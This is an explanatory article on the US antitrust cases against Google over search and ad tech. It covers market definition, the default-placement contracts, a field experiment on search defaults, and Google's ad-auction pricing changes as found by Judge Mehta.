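# The US antitrust cases against Google over search and advertising technology, and what they mean for competition in AI

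## The two cases and the law they applied

*United States v. Google LLC* is the title of two separate antitrust cases in which US federal courts found that Google had illegally monopolized markets. The first concerns general search engines and the text ads among their results. General search engines, such as Google and Microsoft's Bing, answer queries on any subject from an index of the web. Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington, D.C. ruled against Google in that case in August 2024. The second concerns ad tech, the software that websites use to sell space for display ads (images, text or video) and advertisers use to buy it. Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal district court in Alexandria, Virginia ruled against Google in April 2025. Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025 and Brinkema in September 2026, and neither ordered Google to sell any part of its business.

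The search case concerns Google's own pages, where it answers queries and sells the ads beside the answers. The ad tech case concerns its role as a middleman for ads on other companies' pages. A publisher such as a newspaper manages its ad space with a publisher ad server, and Google's is DFP. An ad exchange auctions each space in real time, and Google's is AdX. Many people now ask chatbots questions they once typed into a search engine, and how much that changes Google's position depends on the markets in which the two courts found it had power.

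### What the Sherman Act forbids

Both cases rest on the Sherman Act of 1890, whose Section 2 forbids monopolizing a market but not merely having a monopoly. *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, gives the offence two elements: the firm has monopoly power in some market, and it has engaged in exclusionary conduct. A firm may therefore take nine-tenths of a market because its product is better, and under the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision it may charge monopoly prices, but it may not win or keep its monopoly by shutting rivals out.

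The law also does not usually require a monopolist to help its competitors. In the search case, a group of states led by Colorado complained about SA360, a Google tool that advertisers use to run campaigns on several platforms at once, because Google had built certain features into it for its own ad platform but not for Microsoft's. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts that Judge Mehta found for Google because it had no duty to deal with Microsoft and, in any case, the states had not shown harm to competition. The judge also declined to decide whether Google had intended to harm competition, because Section 2 does not require such intent.

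Section 1 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, which courts have long read to mean unreasonable restraints. A Section 1 violation requires at least two parties but no monopoly, while a single firm can violate Section 2. Tying, in which a seller requires customers to take one product to get another, can violate both sections, and Judge Brinkema held that Google's tie between DFP and AdX did. In the search case, the Justice Department pleaded only Section 2, although its complaint was almost entirely about contracts.

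### Drawing the market

Courts must decide which products belong in a market before they can measure a firm's share of it. They include whatever buyers would reasonably substitute for the product in question. Economists make this rule more precise with the hypothetical monopolist test. They start with a candidate market, such as all text ads on general search engines, and suppose that one firm sold everything in it and raised the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5 percent. If the increase would be profitable, the candidate is a market. If it would lose money because too many advertisers would switch to other kinds of ad, the candidate is too narrow, and the economists add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

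The test has two well-known weaknesses that matter for Google. First, a firm that already charges a monopoly price has probably raised it to the point where buyers are about to leave, so a further 5 percent increase makes the market look wider than it is. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about the wrapping material. Second, users pay nothing for search, so there is no price to raise by 5 percent. The test can instead consider whether users would accept slightly worse results, but a drop in quality is much harder to measure than a price increase.

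To define a market, courts also use practical signs from *Brown Shoe*, a 1962 Supreme Court case, such as whether the industry treats the product as a distinct line of business and whether the product has distinctive characteristics or its own set of customers. Judge Mehta relied on several of these. Google had proposed a market for "query responses" that included social media and specialized sites such as Expedia and Yelp. The judge rejected it, the Congressional Research Service explains, because a travel site may replace Google for booking a hotel but cannot answer the same range of queries as a general search engine.

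Google argued that the relevant advertising market was all digital advertising. Judge Mehta held that search ads form a separate market because they respond to what a person has just asked for and so reach customers more precisely. Within that market, which includes ads on shopping and travel sites, he recognized a narrower one for text ads on general search engines. He found that Google had monopoly power in the narrower market but not in the wider one. The states had also proposed a market for all advertising on general search engines, which he did not accept as a separate market. The market boundaries explain much of the outcome, but the judge had a further reason for ruling in Google's favor in the wider market, which concerned how monopoly power is proved in court.

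### Proving power

Monopoly power is the power to control prices or exclude competition. A plaintiff can prove it directly by showing that the firm has profitably held prices well above the competitive level. Plaintiffs more often prove it indirectly, partly because the competitive price can't be observed in a monopolized market. Indirect proof requires a dominant market share and barriers to entry. Share alone is not enough, because even a firm with 90 percent of a market has to keep its prices competitive if rivals could quickly enter.

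In general search Google's share was over 89 percent, and Judge Mehta identified four main barriers around it:

- the capital cost of building a search engine
- Google's control of the key distribution channels
- its brand
- scale, meaning the volume of queries and clicks that a search engine collects and learns from

The judge found no such barriers in search advertising as a whole, so Google had no monopoly power there, regardless of its market share. A chatbot matters to this part of the case to the extent that it gets around one of the four barriers.

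The ad tech markets are even narrower. They cover only tools for open-web display ads, which appear on websites that sell their space through other companies' software. They exclude ads inside a service like Facebook. The court found that Google had a 91 percent share of publisher ad servers, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication. The government also alleged a monopoly in advertiser ad networks, which mostly smaller advertisers use to buy ads, but that claim failed for lack of evidence.

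### Who has to prove what

Most of what hurts a rival is ordinary competition. To distinguish exclusionary conduct from competition on the merits, American courts often use a sequence of steps from *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), in which the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The plaintiff must first show that the conduct harmed competition, not just a competitor. The burden then shifts to the defendant to offer a procompetitive justification, such as a better product or a lower cost that the conduct made possible. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff must either rebut the justification or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

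At the first step, a plaintiff does not have to prove how rivals would have fared without the monopolist's conduct. No one can know that for certain in Microsoft's case, and the appeals court did not want a monopolist to benefit from that uncertainty. It required only that the conduct be reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Microsoft's continued monopoly. The court was stricter about remedies. It threw out an order to split Microsoft in two and wanted clearer evidence of causation before any breakup.

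Judge Mehta followed the sequence closely. The plaintiffs showed that Google's default contracts, which paid browser and phone makers to preset its search engine, had closed off a large part of the market, denied rivals scale and reduced their incentive to invest. Google claimed three kinds of benefit: a better experience for users, stronger competition among browsers and phones, and gains for the people who buy phones and use browsers. The judge rejected all three. According to the Congressional Research Service, a common reason was that none of the benefits required the defaults to be exclusive. The analysis therefore ended at the second step, and the judge did not have to weigh any proven benefit against the harm.

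Virginia is in a different circuit, the Fourth, whose appeals court held in *Duke Energy v. NTE* (2024) that judges should consider the combined effect of a monopolist's acts when those acts add up to one campaign. That approach suits a case about a tie and many auction rules, any one of which might look minor alone.

### First-price and second-price auctions

Google sells search text ads by auction, and AdX auctions ad space on other companies' websites, so understanding the price evidence in both cases takes a little auction theory. Suppose three advertisers value an ad space at $5, $4 and $2 per thousand impressions (an impression is one chance to show one ad to one user). In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid, here $4. Each advertiser does best by bidding its true value. If the first advertiser bid only $3, it would lose a space worth $5 that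 it could have had for $4, and if it bid $6, it would gain nothing and risk paying more than $5. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Bidding $5 would leave the first advertiser no gain, so it tries to bid just above $4, which means guessing what the others will bid. The seller may collect about the same under either rule, but the price can be influenced in different ways. In the second-price auction, anyone who can raise the runner-up's bid or the floor price (the lowest price the seller will accept) can make the winner pay more. A floor of $4.50, for example, raises the price from $4 to $4.50 without changing the winner. In the first-price auction, the first advertiser could win with a bid of $4.01 if it saw the other bids before making its own. AdX moved from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019.

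### From complaint to appeal

Each court split its case into two stages, the first on whether Google had broken the law and the second on what to do about it, so each case has had two trials. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) recites the main steps in search, and the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* does the same for ad tech. With the press reports of the appeals and the later ad tech rulings, they give this chronology:

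- 20 October 2020: the Justice Department and 11 states sue Google over search.
- 17 December 2020: Colorado and 37 other states and territories file a second search suit. Judge Mehta later tries the two together.
- 24 January 2023: the Justice Department and a group of states sue over ad tech.
- 12 September to 16 November 2023: search trial on liability. Before it opened, Judge Mehta had thrown out several claims, among them that Google harmed competition in search by limiting the visibility of specialized sites.
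- 5 August 2024: Judge Mehta finds Google liable.
- September 2024: ad tech trial on liability, which lasts 15 days.
- 17 April 2025: Judge Brinkema finds Google liable.
- 22 April to 9 May 2025: search hearing on remedies.
- 2 September 2025: Judge Mehta's opinion on remedies. The final judgment follows on 5 December.
- 22 September to 6 October 2025: ad tech trial on remedies, with closing arguments on 21 November.
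- 16 January 2026: Google appeals in the search case and asks for a pause of the ruling in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026).
- 3 February 2026: the Justice Department and a group of states file their own appeals against the search remedies.
- 2 September 2026: Judge Brinkema orders changes to Google's ad tech conduct and refuses a breakup. Her opinion stays sealed for two weeks while both sides check it for confidential material.

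| | Search | Ad tech |
|---|---|---|
| Court and judge | District of Columbia, Amit Mehta | Eastern District of Virginia, Leonie Brinkema |
| Markets proved | General search services; general search text ads | Publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for open-web display ads |
| Markets not proved | Search advertising (a market, but no monopoly power); general search advertising (not a separate market) | Advertiser ad networks |
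| Conduct condemned | Exclusive default contracts with browser developers, phone makers and carriers | The tie between DFP and AdX; a series of other anticompetitive acts |
| Remedy | Six-year ban on exclusive contracts; data and search results for approved rivals; no sale of Chrome or Android | Connections to rival tools; limits on favouring its own; no sale of AdX or DFP |
| Appeal status, 5 December 2026 | Appeals by both sides at the D.C. Circuit | Justice Department left an appeal open in September |

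The parties jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to give the search appeal priority and hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google's argument concerns the second element of the offence. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it contends, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google has some support for this argument, because Judge Mehta accepted that its search engine is better than its rivals and that Apple and the others choose it partly for that reason. If the appeals court decides that this settles the matter, it will overturn both the finding and the remedies.

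The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding and toughen the remedy. They object most to the decision that lets Google keep sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without a ban on paying for defaults, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In the trial court, Google has accused the enforcers of demanding measures that go beyond the remedies order.

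The ad tech case is at an earlier stage. Judge Brinkema gave the parties 30 days from 2 September to propose a final judgment (Rijo, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026). Each side normally has 60 days after a final judgment to appeal when the federal government is a party. The Department of Justice (2026) welcomed the ruling as "substantial relief" and said it was still considering its options. Private plaintiffs are continuing their own cases, relying on the 2025 finding. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a certified class of website publishers have urged a federal judge in New York not to let Google pause a scheduled ad tech trial, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

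## How paid default placement kept rivals out of search

Judge Mehta's opinion of August 2024 describes a loop. Google pays phone makers and browser developers to make its search engine the default, and most users never change it. Their queries and clicks go to Google, which uses the data to improve its results and its ads. Better ads bring in more revenue, so Google can outbid any rival for the next contract. The judge found that these steps together kept rivals from competing. Researchers have since tested some of them, and the evidence is stronger for the effect of defaults than for the value of the data.

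### The market

Judge Mehta defined a general search engine as software that returns links to websites and other relevant information in response to a user's query. The relevant market was general search services in the United States. *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024), the Department of Justice's post-trial filing, pointed to two practical signs that these services form their own market. Browsers use only general search engines as defaults, never specialized sites such as Yelp. Choice screens, where some devices ask users to pick a search engine, also list only general ones.

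Google handled about 80 percent of US queries in 2009 and 89.2 percent in 2020, when its share on mobile devices was 94.9 percent. Bing came second with roughly 6 percent of all queries. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo were smaller still, and both got most of their results from Microsoft under syndication deals. A phone maker that wanted a search engine with its own full index of the web could therefore choose only Google or Bing.

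The judge also relied on a 2020 study in which Google concluded that it would not lose much revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. A company with strong competitors would expect to lose users, so the judge took the study as a sign of monopoly power.

### What Google paid for

Google paid its distribution partners $26.3 billion in 2021, nearly four times everything else it spent on search. It usually paid them a revenue share, a percentage of what it earned from ads on searches that began at the partner's preset search box.

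Apple received by far the largest payments. It put Google in its Safari browser in 2002 without payment, and in 2005 Google agreed to share revenue with Apple and required that Google be the default. The Justice Department showed at trial that when Apple wanted to let Safari users choose between Google and Yahoo in 2007, Google replied that it would not share revenue without default placement. A 2016 amendment required Apple to keep its use of the default substantially the same, which limited how far Apple could answer queries with its own suggestions. The 2020 payment equalled 17.5 percent of Apple's operating profit, and by 2022 the payment had almost doubled to an estimated $20 billion a year. Kevin Murphy, an economist who testified for Google, disclosed in court that Apple received 36 percent of Google's revenue from Safari searches.

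The contract covered every mode of Safari, including private browsing. DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, testified that the company met with Apple about 20 times in 2018 and 2019 to try to become the default for private browsing alone. He blamed the Google contract for the failure of the talks. John Giannandrea, the Apple executive in charge of search, said they failed because DuckDuckGo relied on Bing for its results and he doubted that it was as private as its marketing claimed.

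Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, depended on Google even more than Apple did. Google's payments covered about 80 percent of Mozilla's operating budget. Opera and several smaller browsers had similar contracts.

Google used two contracts on Android phones. Android is free and open source, but phone makers need a license from Google to include the Play Store, from which people install most of their apps. Google gave them this license at no charge under a Mobile Application Distribution Agreement. In return, they had to install Google's search widget and its Chrome browser and put the widget on the home screen. This agreement still allowed them to add a rival's search engine next to Google's. Under the second contract, Google shared its search revenue with manufacturers such as Samsung and Motorola, and with the carriers AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, if they agreed not to preinstall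 any rival. A Google executive testified in a separate case, brought by the game developer Epic Games, that Google had agreed to pay Samsung $8 billion over four years for default placement of its search engine, voice assistant and app store.

Some partners applied these terms cautiously. The startup Branch made software that searched inside the apps on a phone, which is not general search. Its founder, Alex Austin, testified that Samsung and others made Branch remove features, including links to the web, because they feared breaching their contracts with Google.

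Google argued that none of these contracts was exclusive, because users could change the default in the settings and Apple was free to list Bing and DuckDuckGo as alternatives. Judge Mehta looked at the contracts' practical effect. Each one reserved for Google the places where people start their searches, and few people used rivals that took several taps in a settings menu to reach.

### How much of the market the contracts closed

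Michael Whinston, an MIT economist who testified for the Justice Department, calculated what portion of US general search queries came through the search boxes that the contracts covered:

| Partners | Where Google was the default | Share of US queries |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Safari on iPhones, iPads and Macs | 28% |
| Android manufacturers and carriers | Search widget, Chrome and manufacturers' own browsers | 19.4% |
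| Mozilla and smaller browser developers | Firefox, Opera and others | 2.3% |

About half of all queries went through defaults that Google paid for. Another 20 percent came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is the default without paying anyone. Rivals could compete for only the remaining 30 percent without having to displace Google as the default. The contracts also closed off about 45 percent of the market for text ads on general search engines, which is relevant to how Google could raise ad prices. Judge Mehta concluded that the agreements "foreclose a substantial portion of the general search services market," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Loses US Antitrust Suit On Search Deals for Defaults* (2024).

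Half is almost certainly enough to count as substantial foreclosure. Under Section 1, courts usually look for foreclosure of 40 or 50 percent, and the appeals court said in *Microsoft* that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate Section 2 at a lower figure. Google and the plaintiffs disagreed about which queries to count. Google argued that most people who search through Safari would choose Google anyway, so a contract forecloses only the queries that rivals would have won without it, which could be a very small share. Judge Mehta counted all the queries that the contracts covered, partly because no one can observe what would have happened without them.

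### Why users stay with the default

The best evidence that defaults matter came from Microsoft's Edge browser, which presets Bing. Bing's share of searches on Edge was about 80 percent and Google's about 20 percent, the reverse of the usual pattern. The judge accepted that some Edge users may simply like Microsoft's products, but did not believe that loyalty alone could explain such a large difference. Antonio Rangel, a behavioral economist at the California Institute of Technology, testified for the government that people search mostly out of habit and rarely consider which search engine they are using.

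Edge is a less convincing example if one looks at Windows as a whole. Microsoft presets Edge and Bing on Windows computers, but most people install Chrome and search with Google. The minority who stay on Edge either prefer it or don't care much about browsers.

Firefox is closer to a natural experiment, because its default changed while its users stayed the same. Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo in the United States at the end of 2014, in return for a reported $375 million a year. StatCounter, a web analytics firm, compared the Firefox version with the new default to the one before it. The new default roughly tripled Yahoo's share of searches, from 10 percent to about 29 percent, but Google kept 64 percent, down from 82. Mozilla ended the contract in 2017 and went back to Google. Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chief executive at the time of the search trial, testified that the switch had failed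 and that users had been unhappy with Yahoo.

Google itself forecast a much bigger effect on phones. In 2020 it estimated that if Apple switched the default to another search engine, Google would lose 60 to 80 percent of its queries on iPhones and iPads. That would have cost it $28.2 billion to $32.7 billion in net revenue. These figures explain why Google was willing to pay Apple so much. They are also hard to reconcile with its argument that users choose it freely and can easily switch back.

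### From queries to better results

A search engine can use its users' clicks to improve its results. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and click the third, the third is probably better, and the engine can move it up. One of Google's ranking systems, Navboost, stores 13 months of such clicks and uses them to decide which pages to show for a query. The Department of Justice argued that the data help at nearly every stage, from choosing which pages to crawl and index to interpreting misspelled queries and arranging the finished page. A search engine with more traffic can also test more changes, because each test needs a certain number of searches to show whether the change improved the results.

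Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its competitors combined, and 19 times as many on mobile. Bing would have needed over 17 years to collect as much search data as Google collected in 13 months. The difference matters most for rare queries, such as the name of a small-town plumber, because a search engine may never have received them before. An analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases found that 93 percent had appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing. On mobile, 98.4 percent had appeared only on Google.

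Google argued that more data brings diminishing returns and that its engineers deserve the credit for its results. Its computer science expert, Edward Fox, ran parts of Google's search system on much less data, an amount comparable to Bing's, and reported only a small loss of quality, but Judge Mehta was not persuaded.

### From ad revenue to the next contract

Queries also bring advertisers. Google took in over $146 billion from search ads in 2021, while Bing took in less than $12 billion the following year. Google's payments for defaults alone were more than twice Bing's revenue. A larger search engine also tends to earn more from each search, because more advertisers compete for each ad space and the engine has more click data to predict which ad a user will want.

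An example with invented numbers shows how this affects bidding for a default. Suppose Google earns $40 per thousand searches on a browser and pays the developer 36 percent, or $14.40. A rival earns only $20 per thousand searches, and if it became the default, users would switch back to Google for 30 percent of the browser's searches. The rival would then earn $14 for every thousand searches the browser used to send Google. Even if it paid the developer all of that revenue, it would be offering less than Google does.

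Microsoft tried to win the Safari default, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it had been ready to lose as much as $15 billion a year on the deal. Apple turned it down. Eddy Cue, the Apple executive who negotiated with Google, testified that no price would have been enough because Bing's results were not as good as Google's. His testimony is probably Google's best evidence that it won the contract on quality. It isn't conclusive, because according to the court, Bing's results were worse partly because Bing lacked the queries that the default would have brought.

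The payments also gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine. Apple estimated that running one would cost $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on search technology, and it would have lost its revenue share from Google. Smaller companies had even less chance of competing. Neeva, an ad-free search engine founded by former Google executives, closed its consumer service in 2023 after failing to get default placement on any major device or browser. Still, the contracts did not remove every incentive to invest, since Microsoft had spent almost $100 billion on search over two decades.

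### An experiment that paid people to use Bing

The trial evidence on defaults relied on comparisons between Edge and Safari users, who differ in other ways too, and on companies' forecasts, which may be wrong. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026; first version January 2025) avoided these problems by randomly assigning people to different conditions. The five economists recruited 2,354 Americans who used desktop computers, 96 percent of whom did most of their searches on Google. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it.

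The experiment had a control group and three treatment groups:

- *Active choice.* Participants said which search engine they wanted as their default and received help setting it.
- *Default change.* Participants could earn $10 by switching for two days. After that they received no reminder to switch back.
- *Switch bonus.* Participants could earn a payment, usually $10, by switching for two weeks. At the end they had to choose a search engine again, this time without any payment.

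When Google users had to choose a search engine, only 1.2 percent picked Bing. This is good evidence for Google. If people had kept it only because changing the settings was a nuisance, many more would have switched when offered help. Bing users were less attached to their search engine, and 14 percent chose Google.

By contrast, 58 percent of the Google users offered the $10 switch bonus moved to Bing, and a third of those stayed with it after the payments stopped. The only important difference between them and the active choice group was that they had used Bing for two weeks. Asked why they had chosen to stay, 66 percent said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57 percent said that they had got used to it. Bing users who tried Google hardly changed their minds, presumably because they already knew Google well.

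In the default change group, 81 percent of Google users took the $10, and all of them were on Bing during the two paid days. Bing's share of this group was still 66 percent after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. Of those still using Bing at the end, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to.

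Responses to other payments showed that people differ widely in how much they care which search engine they use. Offering Google users $1 to switch to Bing for two weeks brought Bing's share among them to 31 percent, while offering $25 brought it only to 74 percent. Many people are nearly indifferent, but a sizeable minority would not give up Google even for the larger payment.

Allcott and colleagues conclude that defaults work mainly by keeping people from trying the alternative. In their model, the effort of switching hardly matters, but 34 percent of users pay no attention to which search engine they have, and many others underestimate Bing. Removing all these obstacles in the model would raise Bing's share of the US desktop market from 11 to 24 percent. In a ProMarket article about the experiment, they accept that Google is better but argue that users overestimate the difference.

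The model also shows why Google and the government could disagree so widely about foreclosure, since its estimates depend on what would replace Google's contracts. If Chrome asked new users to choose a search engine, Bing's share would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If every browser preset Bing, its share would rise by 39 points, but the average user would be worse off by $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would end up on Bing. If browsers preset Bing at first and asked users to choose after they had tried it, Google would lose 15 points and users would be about as well off as before.

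Evidence from outside the experiment fits its result for choice screens. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (2025) that the choice screen the European Union obtained from Google on Android had little effect on market shares. Similar measures in Russia had a much larger effect, but Russians already knew Yandex, a strong local search engine. Both results are what one would expect if lack of experience with rival search engines is the main obstacle to switching.

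The experiment has limits that matter for the court case. It covered only desktop computers, whereas most queries under Google's contracts come from phones, where changing a default may be harder. The participants were paid online survey takers who were richer and better educated than Americans in general. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had consulted for Google in litigation, and Microsoft provided data from Bing.

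### Whether more clicks make a better search engine

The same researchers used Bing's internal records to test the court's finding on scale. They followed queries that were new to Bing and measured how the click-through rate, the share of searches in which someone clicks on a result, rose as Bing gathered more data. The rate rose with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each doubling of the data adds the same amount. They estimate that with all of Google's data, Bing's click-through rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. The court's comparison of 13 months with 17 years implies that Google collects about 16 times as much data as Bing, which is four doublings, so each doubling adds about a third of a percentage point.

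Even this small improvement might not attract many users. For some participants who had switched to Bing, the browser extension reversed the order of the ordinary search results, putting the least relevant first. They noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could be as large as 9 points. The finding agrees with Google's own 2020 study of lower quality and is a problem for both sides. If users respond so little to quality, data that improve the results will not bring in many more of them, which weakens the government's feedback-loop argument. Google's better results would also be a poor explanation for its 89 percent share.

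Earlier studies disagree about how much user data improves search results. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, found little sign that results became less accurate when search engines kept users' data for less time. *Complementarities in Learning from Data* (2023), by Maximilian Schaefer and Geza Sapi, found that Yahoo's results improved with more data on a query, and improved faster when Yahoo also knew more about the people searching. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), Tobias Klein and colleagues worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, keeping its software the same and changing only how much data it could use. Cliqz's results for popular queries were about as good as Google's, and nearly all of the gap in quality came from rare queries.

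These findings are compatible if data matter a great deal to a small search engine, especially for rare queries, and much less to one as large as Bing. In that case the contracts harmed companies such as Neeva more than they harmed Microsoft. Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of the role of data speculative because it depends on strong assumptions. It also leaves out ad revenue and other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of an index over more searches. Google's ability to outbid its rivals may come more from its larger pool of advertisers than from better search results, but neither the experiment nor the analysis of Bing records tested this.

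### Google's defense and its appeal

Google argued at trial that the payments were ordinary competition, like paying a supermarket for good shelf space. Search engines competed for the default, it said, and the best offer won. Courts sometimes accept "competition for the contract" as a defense, because rivals who lose one round can bid again in the next. The Department of Justice replied that Google had not shown any effective competition of this kind. Judge Mehta agreed, finding that Apple and the other companies it paid had no realistic alternative to Google, because leaving would have meant giving up hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars that no one else could replace.

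Google also justified the payments by what they funded. Mozilla could not afford to develop Firefox without the money, and the Android contracts helped pay for a free operating system and, Google said, for cheaper and better phones. The government replied that Android did not need the contracts to succeed and that Google had not shown that these benefits reached consumers. Mozilla's dependence on Google did not save Google from liability, but it later influenced the judge's decision not to ban payments for defaults.

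On appeal, Google has based its whole case on competition on the merits, a principle that it says "disposes of this case," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google argues that if browser developers chose its search engine for its quality, it should not lose the case because it also paid them. The enforcers have argued throughout that the contracts kept rivals out of the main places where people search, which quality could not have done. They say this shut out even rivals that might have become better with more users.

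The experiment supports part of each side's argument, but it probably won't decide the appeal, because the evidence on liability closed more than a year before the first version of the paper appeared. The outcome is more likely to depend on how much proof of causation the judges think the law requires. If the government must show how many queries Google's rivals would have won without the contracts, Google has a good chance of overturning the ruling. If the judges apply the looser *Microsoft* standard, as Judge Mehta did, Google will find it much harder to defend contracts that cover half of all queries.

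## How Google raised the price of search text ads

Google's default contracts closed about half of US searches to rivals, and advertisers buy ads where people search. Judge Mehta found that Google used this position to raise the price of text ads for years without losing advertisers to Bing. Google also removed reports and settings that advertisers had relied on to control their spending. The higher prices mattered as evidence of monopoly power and as a harm that the contracts had helped to cause, but they were not illegal in themselves, since a monopolist may set its own prices.

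### How the auction works

Google holds an auction whenever someone enters a query that advertisers want to target. Advertisers choose keywords in advance, such as "running shoes," and state the most they will pay for a click. They pay only when someone clicks, so Google has to consider how many clicks an ad will attract as well as the bid. If one advertiser bids $3 and its ad attracts a click in 2 percent of searches, Google can earn at most 6 cents per search on average. If another bids $2 but its ad attracts a click in 5 percent of searches, Google can earn up to 10 cents.

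In its simplest form, the auction ranks ads by bid times predicted quality. Quality here means the predicted share of searches in which the user clicks on the ad. The winner pays just enough per click to keep its place. If the winner's ad has quality q1, and the runner-up bids b2 with quality q2, the lowest price p that keeps the winner in first place satisfies p × q1 = b2 × q2. The price is therefore:

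p = b2 × q2 / q1

This is a second-price auction adjusted for quality, so an advertiser with a better ad pays less for the same position. Google's actual score, which it called long-term value, also reflected how well the ad fit the query and how useful its landing page was.

Because a results page has several ad positions, advertisers don't always do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks an hour and the next one 90, and three advertisers with equally good ads value a click at $10, $8 and $2. If they all bid those amounts, the first advertiser pays the second's bid of $8 a click and gains $200 an hour. If the first bid $7, it would drop to second place, pay the third's bid of $2 a click and gain $720 an hour. This gives advertisers a reason to bid low, and a seller can raise its revenue by making low bids riskier.

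### Squashing

Google's staff called the settings that affected prices "pricing knobs." One of them, squashing, reduced the advantage of a high-quality ad over the ads below it. A common way to model this is to raise quality to a power s between 0 and 1. Ads then rank by b × q^s, and the winner pays:

p = b2 × (q2 / q1)^s

At s = 1 quality counts in full, and at s = 0 only the bids matter. Suppose the winner bids $3 and its ad attracts a click in 10 percent of searches, while the runner-up bids $2 and has half the winner's quality. The winner's price then depends on the exponent:

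| Exponent s | Winner's price per click |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 |
| 0.75 | $1.19 |
| 0.5 | $1.41 |
| 0 | $2.00 |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.5 raises the price by 41 percent, even though neither advertiser changes its bid and the same ad stays in first place.

Squashing can also reduce Google's revenue. If the winner had bid only $1.20, it would still have won at s = 1 and paid $1.00 a click. At s = 0.5 it would lose to the runner-up, who would pay about $1.70 a click but attract half as many clicks. Google's revenue per thousand searches would fall from $100 to about $85. Squashing also lowers the price when the winner has the worse ad. Yahoo researchers who studied this family of formulas in 2007 found that the most profitable exponent depends on whether advertisers who value clicks more also tend to have ads that attract more clicks. Google could not work out the best setting from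 the formula alone and had to test it on real searches.

The model is much simpler than Google's auction. Judge Mehta described the effect of squashing but didn't give an exponent. Google raised the score of a runner-up whose predicted click rate was far below the best ad's, which made the auction closer and increased the price the winner paid. Google's actual score combined several measures of quality with settings that engineers adjusted by hand. The model therefore explains why prices rose, but not by how much.

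### Format pricing and randomized ranking

Many text ads include extra features, which Google calls formats, such as a phone number or links to several pages of the advertiser's site. Formats make the ad larger and attract more clicks, and Google charges for them through a setting called format pricing. In the squashing example, the winner was willing to pay $3 but needed to pay only $1 to stay first. Charging for formats lets Google collect part of the remaining $2. Advertisers never pay more than their maximum bid, so prices can rise most for those with the largest gap between bid and price. Whinston, the government's economist, testified that a 2017 project called Momiji raised text ad prices by about 15 percent in this way.

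In 2019 Google introduced what it called the randomized generalized second-price auction (rGSP). When two ads had similar scores, Google sometimes gave the higher position to the ad with the lower score. An advertiser that wanted to be sure of its position had to bid well above the next advertiser.

Suppose the top three ads are equally good, and the second and third advertisers bid $2.10 and $2.00 a click. To avoid being swapped with the third, the second advertiser raises its bid to $2.50. It still pays $2.00 a click, but the first advertiser now pays $2.50 instead of $2.10. Each advertiser that bids more to protect its position raises the price for the one above it. Google's staff considered randomized ranking a better tool for adjusting prices than format pricing.

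### Price increases that looked like noise

Google tests changes to the auction on a fraction of its searches before introducing them everywhere, which lets it compare prices and clicks with those on unchanged searches. Because an extra click costs Google almost nothing, a 5 percent price increase is profitable if clicks fall by less than 4.8 percent, and a 15 percent increase is profitable if they fall by less than 13 percent. The judge relied on experiments in which increases of 5 to 15 percent were profitable.

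These experiments closely resemble the hypothetical monopolist test. The cellophane fallacy does not undermine them, because Google's increases succeeded even after years of rising prices. Still, an experiment on some searches can't fully predict the effect of raising all prices, because advertisers may take months to change their budgets.

Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's advertising business, testified that changes to the auction had raised prices by as much as 5 percent for the typical advertiser and perhaps 10 percent for some queries. He said Google tended not to tell advertisers about the changes. In 2019, when Google was at risk of missing a revenue target, he wrote that his team was "shaking the cushions" for changes that would bring in more money.

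Judge Mehta found that this secrecy was deliberate. As he recounted in his remedies opinion, Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for "noise," the ordinary ups and downs of an auction. Advertisers complained at trial that the pricing was a "black box." Most could see that a click cost more than the month before, but they could not tell whether a competitor had raised its bid or Google had changed the rules.

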